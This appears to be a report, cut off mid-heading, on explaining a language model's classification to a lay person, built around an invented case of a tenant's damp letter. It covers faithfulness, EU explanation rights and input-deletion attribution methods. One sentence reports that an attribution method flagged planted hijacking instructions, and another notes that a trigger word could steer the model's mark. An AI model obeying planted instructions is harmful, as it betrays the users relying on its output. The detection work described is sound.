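# Explaining a language model's conclusion to a lay person and stating how often such conclusions are wrong

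## What is being explained

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes text in reply. Organisations use these models to sort letters, summarise case files and recommend decisions, and a person affected by the result may want to know why the model reached its conclusion and how far to rely on it. Explainable AI is the research field that studies these questions. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language software, describes explainability as the extent to which someone can present a model's internal mechanics in terms a human understands. It attributes much of the confusion in the field to researchers leaving vague which mechanics and which human they mean. In this report, the human is a lay person, and the mechanics are whatever led the model from one text to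 one conclusion.

### From prompt to answer

Before a model can work on a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Damp" might be a single token and "uninhabitable" three or four. Everything the model receives before it answers makes up the prompt: instructions, documents, examples. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) sets out how these steps add up to a probability for a whole text of n tokens:

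p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". To write an answer, the program picks one token, often but not always the most probable, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. A short answer such as "not urgent" takes only a few runs. If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.7 and "urgent" 0.3 at the first step, a program that picks at random in proportion to those probabilities will sometimes answer "not urgent" and sometimes "urgent" to the same prompt.

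Those probabilities depend on two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. Training fixes the weights. A program compares the model's prediction of each next token in an enormous body of text with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The model computes the activations afresh for each prompt. It consists of a sequence of layers, and at each layer and each position in the text, a list of numbers called an activation represents its internal state. In the transformer, the design used for nearly all current language models, each layer updates the list at one position by mixing in information from other positions. A calculation called attention determines how much each position contributes (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models*).

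GPT-3, an OpenAI model that later ones have long since overtaken, has 175 billion weights, 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each activation (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). That comes to about 1.2 million activation numbers for every token, or about 2.4 billion for a prompt that fills GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. None of these numbers has a label such as "urgency", and nobody wrote a rule for urgency into the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that developers do not program a model's strategies directly, and that the strategies it learns in training are "inscrutable to us".

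An office that wants a model to sort letters its own way could train the model further on thousands of past letters, which changes its weights. Brown and colleagues studied an alternative they called in-context learning. The user puts an instruction or some worked examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged. GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 demonstrations, while further training usually takes thousands of examples or more. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as learning that happens during inference, meaning while the model is answering. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns something new from the demonstrations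 or recognises a task from its training.

In-context inference covers any conclusion a model draws from material in its prompt while answering. For example, a model might read a tenancy agreement and conclude that the landlord must pay for a repair. In-context learning is the narrower case where the model has to infer the task itself. Neither changes the model's weights, so whatever rule the model applied existed only in the activations of that run, which the software normally discards.

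### The tenant's letter

In this invented example, a housing office receives more letters than its staff can read on the day they arrive. An employee pastes 40 past letters from tenants into a model's prompt, each with the mark staff gave it at the time, "urgent" or "not urgent". The employee then adds a new letter, in which a tenant reports damp, and asks the model to mark it. The model marks it "not urgent", and the tenant asks why.

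The prompt doesn't define urgency. The model had to infer what this office means by the word from 40 demonstrations, and it may have inferred something other than what the staff meant.

When the tenant asks "Why?", they may want to know what caused the output, whether it is right, or what they can do about it. Each question needs different evidence. To find the cause, someone has to examine the model and the prompt and work out which words in the new letter, or which of the 40 old letters, made the difference. They can do this without seeing the flat. A surveyor with a moisture meter and a copy of the office's repair policy could settle whether the mark is right, even if they know nothing about language models. What the tenant can do depends on whether an employee at the office will read the letter again, whether photographs or a doctor's note would count, and who hears complaints.

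A correct explanation of why the model gave a mark doesn't show whether the mark is right. The damp may be trivial and the mark right, even though the model gave it because the letter was polite. Or the staff may have underrated damp for years and the model may have followed their past marks closely, in which case the explanation would be correct but the mark would be wrong. Advice on what to do can also leave this question open. If adding the word "emergency" would have changed the mark to "urgent", telling the tenant so shows them how to get a letter past the model, but not whether the damp is dangerous.

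### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the office replies, "The model marked your letter 'not urgent' because damp rarely puts anyone in immediate danger." An employee then reruns the prompt with altered letters. A letter about a gas leak, in the same calm wording, is also marked "not urgent", and the damp letter is marked "urgent" as soon as it contains the word "emergency". The office's explanation is then false because danger had little to do with the output, even though the claim about damp is reasonable and many tenants would accept it.

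Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized other researchers for conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. That seems right, since an unconvincing explanation would at least put the judge on guard. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) add a reason to expect this problem in language models particularly. Developers train these models on human writing and then on human ratings of their answers, which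 makes them good at producing explanations that sound like a person's reasons but does not make those explanations faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. An odd explanation may be wrong, or the model may work in a way no person would, and Lyu and colleagues note that one cannot tell which from the oddness alone. In the case just supposed, "Your letter did not contain the word 'emergency'" is much closer to the truth than the sensible sentence about danger, even though it sounds like a feeble excuse.

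*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun 2026), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, treats usefulness, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do, as a third quality separate from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg had already described an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights random meaningful words in the input as the model's reasons when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them not to trust the answer, but the highlights would never reflect what the model had used.

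Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather researchers measure degrees of faithfulness than grade explanations pass or fail. But the field has no agreed scale. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers tend to define faithfulness by whichever test they happen to use, and that the results often cannot be compared. The word can also mislead, because according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers who study fabricated content often call an output faithful when it agrees with the input. A summary that gets the tenant's letter right is faithful in that sense, but that doesn't show how the model came to write it.

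### The four NIST principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), briefly states what an explanation should give its reader. Its principles are written for AI systems that are meant to explain their outputs, either because the law requires it or because users want it.

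The first principle set out by Phillips and colleagues, "explanation", requires only that the system supply some evidence or reason for its output or its process. It sets no standard of quality, so the office's false sentence about danger would satisfy it. The second, "meaningful", requires that the intended recipient be able to understand the explanation. Whether an explanation meets this requirement depends on who the recipient is and what they want it for. A developer looking for a fault needs a different explanation from a tenant deciding whether to appeal. "Explanation accuracy" requires that the explanation correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output, which is the same as faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is correct.

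The last principle is "knowledge limits". A system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. Phillips and colleagues illustrate the two ways of failing with a program that identifies birds. Someone may give it a picture of an apple, or a picture of a bird too blurred to identify. The housing office could face the same two problems with a job application put in the pile by mistake and a letter that says only "It's back again, please call."

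"Meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" are in tension. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may reflect the process accurately but lose its audience, while a short one may be easy to follow but leave out much of the process. Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to everybody. An explanation that repeated back the features readers said they would rely on themselves would convince them entirely but have no connection with the model. Explanations between these extremes take a lot of work to produce. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its method for tracing a model's internal steps took a few hours of human effort on prompts of only tens of words, compared with the thousands of words in forty letters, and even then captured only a fraction of the computation.

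A short explanation can be true even though it is incomplete. "Your letter came out 'not urgent', and when we added the word 'emergency' it came out 'urgent'" is easy to read and, in the supposed case, true, although it omits nearly everything that happened inside the model. Phillips and colleagues themselves defend a tornado warning that gives almost no reasons, because people have to understand it at once and act. So the tension does not justify the sentence about danger. The more awkward problem is that readers will infer things the explanation doesn't say. A tenant who hears about the word "emergency" may conclude that this word decides every letter, which a test on a single letter cannot show.

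"Knowledge limits" requires information that no explanation supplies by itself, namely an error rate. This is the share of answers that are wrong in a stated set of cases, under a stated prompt and model version. A system can hold back its doubtful answers only if someone has decided how much confidence is enough, and that decision depends on how often answers at a given level of confidence are wrong. To measure the error rate, the office would have to run its prompt on many letters whose correct marks it had established independently, and count the mistakes. Phillips and colleagues review dozens of ways to evaluate how meaningful and accurate explanations are, but they left out knowledge limits because they found so little work on evaluating them.

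Two housing offices could send out the same faithful explanation, word for word, even if checks show that 2 in every 100 "not urgent" marks are wrong at one office and 20 in 100 at the other. A tenant at the second office has far better grounds for demanding that somebody read the letter again, but could not know this from the explanation. A faithful explanation can still arouse suspicion, because anyone who learns that the mark depends on the word "emergency" will wonder about tenants who describe serious problems calmly. But the office can only find out how many such tenants there are, and how many of them the model has marked wrongly, by counting.

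## Deciding what the person needs to know

Running altered letters through a model and counting its mistakes both take time, so the office should work out beforehand which results would help the tenant. It knows only that the tenant asked "Why?". People usually mean more by that word than they say, and philosophers and psychologists have long studied what they mean.

### Why this and not that

Most researchers in explainable AI have relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. Tim Miller (2017) objected to this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and surveyed more than 250 social science publications instead. He argued that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it helps a lay person.

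Miller's main finding is that people ask contrastive questions. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than Q, where Q is usually what they expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil out. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but a bad one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

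The tenant could have any of several foils in mind. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who separate contrasts within one object, between two objects, and between two times. The tenant may want to know why the letter was marked "not urgent" rather than "urgent". Or they may have heard that a neighbour's letter about damp was marked "urgent", and want to know what was different about theirs. Or they may have sent much the same letter last winter and got the other mark. In that last case the cause may not be the letter, since the office may have switched to a new version of the model or replaced some of the 40 demonstrations. An accurate reply about the letter's wording would then not answer the tenant's question. Miller notes that people are good at inferring a foil from language and tone, which an employee can do on the telephone. Otherwise, the office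 can ask what the tenant expected.

Knowing the foil also makes explaining easier. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" would have to cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger. Explaining why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" takes only the fact that the animal has six legs. The difference is much larger with a language model, because the explanation has to cover only what separated one mark from the other, not everything that happened between the prompt and the answer.

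Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that all explanation is contrastive. They think some people ask out of plain curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes, with no foil in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also reports that the philosopher Ruben thinks traditional theories of explanation could account for contrasts anyway. The office does not need to settle this dispute, because a tenant who objects to a mark expected a different one, and Van Bouwel and Weber agree that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens.

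A foil is a different output, whereas a counterfactual describes what the output would have been if part of the input had been different. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), researchers often conflate the two, and the distinction blurs when there are only two possible labels. If the only marks are "urgent" and "not urgent", any change that stops a letter being marked "not urgent" gets it marked "urgent". If the office added a third mark, "within a month", a change of wording could move the letter out of "not urgent" without giving the tenant the mark they expected.

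People seem to think in counterfactuals when they look for causes. In an experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants two balls colliding near a gate and asked what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed that participants looked along the path the ball would have taken.

### A few causes, and which ones

Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect a complete account of the causes. They pick out one or two, and various biases influence the choice. He therefore distinguishes finding causes from explaining. A lay person who is shown the whole chain of causes still has to work out the explanation.

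The office can mislead people without writing anything false by choosing which causes to report. Suppose tests show that the model would have labelled the letter "urgent" if it had contained the word "emergency", and also if the office had left out a dozen old letters about damp that staff had marked "not urgent". Both explanations are true, but the first makes the tenant seem responsible for the outcome, while the second makes the office seem responsible. If the office always reported the first kind of cause, its explanations would be faithful but rather self-serving.

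Miller also found that statistics make poor explanations. Telling the tenant that most letters about damp are rated "not urgent" will not satisfy them unless the office can also explain why. He summarises this as "probabilities probably don't matter", though he adds that they matter a great deal to whether an explanation is true. The finding is no reason to leave out the error rate, which shows how often such conclusions are wrong rather than why the model reached this one.

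"Why?" can also be a question about purpose. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, but ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them that way. If the tenant means "What are you doing letting a computer sort my letters?", only the staff who chose to use the model can answer, because tests of the model can't show why they chose it.

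### What the listener already believes

People also fit explanations to what they think the listener believes. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) build this into their definition of a good explanation. They start from counterfactual explanations and argue that one must also consider how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explanation could offer.

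The office could offer the tenant three facts to explain the mark, each of which would have changed the mark had it been different. The letter was about damp, staff had marked nearly all the old letters about damp in the prompt "not urgent", and the new letter gave no date for when the damp began. These are about equally good as counterfactual explanations, but the tenant is already certain of the first, while the second is probably news. The tenant may disbelieve the third, because they remember writing the date on the second page. The office would then have to produce evidence, and while looking for it might discover that its software had cut the letter off after the first page.

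Philosophers disagree about how much the listener should count. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) holds that philosophers first need to clarify the communicative side of explanation. It contrasts this approach with James Woodward's, in which context only fixes the foil and the quality of an explanation does not otherwise depend on the listener. Both views are useful to the office. The tenant's knowledge has no bearing on whether the old letters changed the mark, but it does affect whether this is worth telling them.

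Mahon and colleagues use their definition to explore why it is hard to produce good explanations of language models' outputs. In the tenant's case, one difficulty is that some pattern of activations made the difference inside the model, and the tenant has no beliefs about activations and no way to change them. The things the tenant does have beliefs about, such as how bad the damp is, may have made no difference. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) gives a related reason. Language models perform as well as they do because their representations are spread across very many numbers, and developers struggle to turn regularities in those numbers into anything a user could act on.

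The same work warns that an explanation can make a wrong answer look well supported. A tool that highlights the words that counted most towards "not urgent" may well highlight "a small patch". That would look like a good reason even if a surveyor had found the whole wall soaked.

### What "humane" can mean

A humane explanation should do more than sound kind, and an office can check most of what it should do. The tenant should be able to say in their own words what information the office used and what difference it made. The reply should give them grounds for contesting the mark and the name of someone with the power to change it. It should also describe at least one step the tenant can take that would help get the damp treated, not just improve the model's mark.

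An employee can also easily check a draft for false reassurance by asking what evidence supports each comforting sentence. "We have considered your letter carefully" is untrue if nobody read it. Even "not urgent" may falsely reassure a tenant who takes it for a finding about the wall. Talking down is harder to test for, but one sign is leaving something out because tenants supposedly couldn't cope with it. An office that knows its error rate and withholds it for that reason is talking down to them.

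Miller accepts that when an explanation is meant to build trust, a less likely but more convincing one may sometimes be better. He points out that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. The tenant's goal is to decide whether to push for an inspection, and an explanation chosen to persuade could lead them to forgo an inspection they need.

### Explanation and self-advocacy

Explanations cost money, so an office may ask why it owes the tenant one. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves. She calls this interest informed self-advocacy, and it includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. She argues that the interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid. The repairs department is one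 of these, because a tenant with damp can hardly go to a different one.

One of her examples comes from Washington, D.C., which introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

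People may need an explanation as well as evidence of a mistake. Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down for low-skill jobs after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a parent with that expertise, and would not know what was wrong with the test unless somebody told them why the employer thought it relevant. Similarly, a tenant who learns only that the word "emergency" changes the mark may find this odd, but to argue that their damp is urgent, they need to know what the office means by urgent.

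Vredenburgh asks decision-makers to describe in general terms the rules they apply, and to give the reasons for those rules. She distinguishes this from explaining how a model's output would change if its inputs were different. Her best evidence is an Australian government program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing the details of how the program had handled their own case.

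Vredenburgh considers the serious objection that simplifying an explanation can make it less accurate. Tailoring explanations to each person might solve this, but would be too burdensome for decision-makers. She replies that general rules will usually do if people also have free expert help, like the help caseworkers gave welfare applicants in Indiana before the state tried automating the process. With very complex algorithms, though, simple rules may be so inaccurate that they give people only an illusion of understanding. In that case, Vredenburgh says, the institution should not use the opaque procedure for decisions that impose serious harms or concern things people are entitled to, if those people have no opportunity to learn how to meet the criteria.

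Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The example of the damp letter partly supports this, because the tenant most needs somebody to look at the wall. If an employee promptly read every letter whose mark a tenant disputed, the explanation of the first mark would matter less. It would still matter, because a tenant who believes an employee has already read the letter, or who doesn't know how often the marks are wrong, has little reason to dispute one.

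In-context learning causes a further problem for Vredenburgh's proposal, because the office never wrote a rule. The office could define "urgent" now, and the tenant could use that definition to contest the mark. But the office could not truthfully present the definition as the reason for the model's mark.

### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun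 & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her such information. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

The Court answered that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and neither is "the detailed description of all the steps", a phrase from the judgment quoted in *Computer says no* by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Neither would be concise and intelligible, and a printout of a model's weights has the same problem. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual. The law firm Arthur Cox stresses in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*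 that the purpose of the explanation is to enable the person to give their view of the decision and contest it.

Dun & Bradstreet's duty to explain still applies when trade secrets are involved. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court also ruled that national law cannot, as a general rule, refuse access whenever a trade secret is at risk. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, had written to the trade body for financial service providers about it.

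The housing office could easily describe its procedure, but it would struggle to describe the principles "actually applied", because they existed only in the model's activations. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) raises the same problem about black-box models in general. The office also can't just send the prompt to whoever asks, because the 40 letters in it contain other tenants' personal data.

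The right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation might try to avoid it by claiming that a human makes the final decision. In an earlier case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a client draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By the same reasoning, if employees never open letters that the model has marked "not urgent", it would be hard to argue that a person decides.

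Two newer laws add rights. Article 86 of the AI Act concerns AI systems that the act classes as high-risk, and Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 concerns applications for credit.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 25 May 2018 |
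| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with significant adverse effects that rest on the output of a high-risk AI system, including decisions by people | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the original act |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |

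Douglas (2025) notes in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that organisations use automated systems both to replace human decision-makers and to support them. Article 86 covers both uses, so the right to an explanation remains even when an employee signs off on the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) analyse it together with the GDPR in *Enlightenment 4.0*. Article 18 comes closest to what the tenant needs because it combines the explanation with a review, but it does not cover damp.

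Austria's social affairs ministry gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of Article 86 in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the kinds of use that Article 86 covers. The article is not one of those rules, but it depends on the act's definition of high-risk, so delaying the definition could also delay the right. An office should check the text in force when the request arrives and whether the act covers its system at all. The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public services and setting priorities among emergency calls. Sorting repair letters resembles both but does not clearly fall under either.

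Critics object that an explanation can satisfy the law and still be useless to the person who receives it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a bank that has to explain a refused loan under Article 86. The bank tells the applicant that their account balance is too low and gives an example of an application it would have accepted. The applicant assumes that an application with an even higher balance and a higher income would also be accepted. With a complex model that can be false, so the applicant may save for a year and be refused again. The tenant could make the same mistake by writing a longer letter that includes the word "emergency" and the full history of the damp, only to have it marked "not urgent" again.

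The Court required an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision, and an explanation that predictably misleads them arguably fails that requirement even if it is true. This seems the right reading of the judgment, but the Court set no test for whether a reader has understood, so an office could send useless explanations for years before anyone objected. There is also no single standard to meet. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods separately from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. A report that helps a director show that they took care over a decision may not help a tenant.

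### Questions to settle first

The office can answer most of the following questions by making a telephone call and checking its own procedures, before anyone tests the model. The answers here are for the tenant with damp.

1. What did the person expect instead? "Urgent", because the damp has spread since they last wrote.
2. What do they already believe? They know what they wrote, and they assume that an employee read it. They have not heard of the model or the 40 old letters.
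3. What do they want to do? Get somebody to inspect the flat before winter.
4. Who can change the outcome? A repairs officer, whose name and telephone number should be in the reply.
5. What would help the tenant persuade that officer? The office's own definition of "urgent", whatever in the letter or the old letters made the difference, and how often "not urgent" proves wrong for letters about damp.
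6. What can't the office send? The old letters, because they would identify other tenants.
7. What might the tenant wrongly conclude from the reply? That the damp is harmless, or that the word "emergency" always works.

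## Finding what mattered by changing the input

An employee at the housing office can learn a good deal about the mark without looking inside the model. They change part of the prompt, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. They need only the original prompt, the same version of the model and the same settings, so the office should keep a record of all three.

### Editing one fact

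A counterfactual test starts by rerunning the prompt unchanged to check that the model still marks the letter "not urgent". The employee then edits one fact, leaves every other word alone, and runs the prompt again. Suppose the tenant wrote that the damp is in the hall, the employee changes "the hall" to "my baby's bedroom", and the mark becomes "urgent". The edit clearly matters, but it both moved the damp to a bedroom and introduced a baby. Two more runs, one with "the spare bedroom" and one with damp in the hall and a baby elsewhere in the flat, would show whether either change is enough alone. The employee could also ask the model which change would have altered its answer, but would still have to make that change and rerun the prompt to check the reply.

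Sometimes two edits change the output only when they are made together. In an example from Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a model rejects a job applicant who is neither white nor a man. Changing only her race or only her sex would not have got her an interview, but changing both would have. Anyone who wants to rule out discrimination therefore has to test combinations of edits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, from 7 for three possible edits to 1,023 for ten.

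Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. Huang and Grote point out that a single one will rarely both show someone what they can change to get a better result next time and provide evidence of discrimination, which usually concerns something the person can't change. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. The housing office could easily offer this, and the tenant may well test facts about the flat that no employee would have thought of.

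### Deleting one demonstration

The cause may lie in the 40 old letters rather than the new one. The simplest way to check is to delete one old letter, rerun the prompt, put the letter back and delete the next. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, write the resulting leave-one-out score as

score of x = h(X) − h(X without x)

Here X is the full set of demonstrations, x is one of them, and h is a number taken from the output, such as the probability of "not urgent". If that probability is 0.9 with all 40 letters and 0.6 without letter 12, letter 12 scores 0.3. Deleting a letter also moves every later letter up one place, and models can be sensitive to the order of demonstrations, so a small score may not show that the letter mattered.

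Leave-one-out fails when demonstrations duplicate each other. Suppose letters A and B both describe damp, staff marked both "not urgent", and either one is enough to make the model mark the new letter "not urgent". The other 38 letters make no difference. Deleting only A or only B changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score 0, and the office could wrongly conclude that no old letter mattered.

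### Averaging over many deletions

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was designed for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Applied to a prompt, it measures how much a demonstration adds to every possible selection of the others, and averages the results:

φ(x) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ h(S with x) − h(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of demonstrations that leaves out x, |S| is the number of demonstrations in S, and n is the total number. The fraction with factorials weights each set by how often exactly those demonstrations come before x when all n are added to an empty prompt one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is how far the output moves when x is added, averaged over all possible orders.

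With only A and B to consider, each weight is ½, so

φ(A) = ½ × [h(A) − h(neither)] + ½ × [h(A and B) − h(B)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

B also gets 0.5, so the two values add up to 1, the whole difference the letters make. Naudot and colleagues work through the opposite case, in which the output appears only if both items are present. The table compares the two cases.

| | Either letter is enough | It takes both letters |
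|---|---|---|
| h with neither letter | 0 | 0 |
| h with A only | 1 | 0 |
| h with B only | 1 | 0 |
| h with both | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each letter | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each letter | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value avoids the false zeros, but it is the same in both columns, even though the difference between them matters to the tenant. Suppose the tenant could show that staff had marked letter A wrongly. Removing A would change the mark if it required both letters, but not if either letter was enough and B stayed in the prompt.

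So the office should run the four prompts and tell the tenant what happened, rather than send either kind of score: "Two earlier letters about damp led to this mark, and either would have been enough. The mark stayed the same when we took out either letter, but changed to 'urgent' when we took out both." An office that can run only leave-one-out can guard against false zeros with one extra run that deletes all the old letters about damp at once.

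### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

Calculating exact Shapley values for 40 letters would take far too many runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the importance of each part of a prompt from a small number of random deletions. Their method has these steps:

1. Divide the material in the prompt into parts, such as sentences or letters.
2. Delete a random selection of parts, giving each part an even chance of staying.
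3. Calculate how probable the original answer is under the shortened prompt.
4. Repeat with other random selections, 32 to 256 times in their tests.
5. Fit a linear model, which predicts the result by adding up one weight for each part that stayed in. The weights are the attribution scores.

The linear model predicts log(p / (1 − p)) rather than the probability p, since p can't go below 0 or above 1. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few parts matter, so the method can work with fewer runs than there are parts. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

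Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. With only 32 deletions, the method matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on the model's attention. When a text contained hidden instructions planted to hijack the answer, the method ranked them as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

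It is less clear how well this would work for the 40 letters. The answer to a factual question often depends on one or two sentences, but a model that has to infer what an office means by "urgent" may draw a little on every letter, so setting most weights to zero would be a mistake. Adding up weights also can't represent duplicates properly. When either letter A or letter B is enough, an ordinary linear fit gives each a weight of 0.5. It then predicts 0.25 with neither letter and 1.25 with both, when the true values are 0 and 1. The office could catch such failures by comparing the fitted model's predictions with the results of a few deletions left out of the fit.

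### Answers that vary between runs

When the program picks answers at random and "not urgent" has a probability of 0.7, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 42% of the time. An employee who changed a word, ran the prompt once and got "urgent" might think the edit caused a change that happened only by chance.

The remedy is to run both versions many times and compare how often each gives "not urgent". With 10 runs, the observed share will usually be within about 28 percentage points of the true probability, and with 100 runs within about 9. Some providers report the probability of each possible answer, and then one run of each version is enough. The employee could also set the program always to pick the most probable answer, but this hides how close the decision was, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 would produce the same mark every time. The test also has to reflect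 how the office produced the mark. If the original program picked at random, the tenant should hear that the same letter is sometimes marked "urgent".

The Shapley values should add up to the total difference the demonstrations make, because every intermediate result is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels out. Naudot and colleagues show that random answers can also make this total wrong if the program draws a new answer each time. Storing the first answer for each selection of letters and reusing it corrects the total, but if that answer was a fluke, it still affects the result.

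### The cost for 40 letters

The last column of this table shows the cost if every version of the prompt needs 100 runs because the provider doesn't report probabilities.

| Method | Versions of the prompt | Runs at 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| One edit to the new letter | 2 | 200 |
| Leave-one-out | 41 | 4,100 |
| Leave-one-out plus every pair | 821 | 82,100 |
| Random deletions, as in ContextCite | 32 to 256 | 3,200 to 25,600 |
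| Exact Shapley values | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | about 110 trillion |

At one run per second, computing exact Shapley values would take about 35,000 years even without repeating any runs, so researchers estimate them from a sample of selections. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that read both pictures and text, used samples of 1,500 selections for inputs that averaged about 25 parts each. The estimates did not satisfy the Shapley rules exactly, partly because of sampling noise.

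Naudot and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer runs because it calculates Shapley values only within a small window of neighbouring items, which slides along the prompt. For 40 letters and a window of three, this takes at most 304 runs. But if A is the fifth letter and B the thirtieth, the method never removes both together, so both would score 0 again. Running the deletions on a smaller model also reduces computation, though *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller stand-ins gave scores less faithful to the original model. An office that used a stand-in would have to tell the tenant that it had tested a different model from the one that marked their letter.

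### Edits written by a language model

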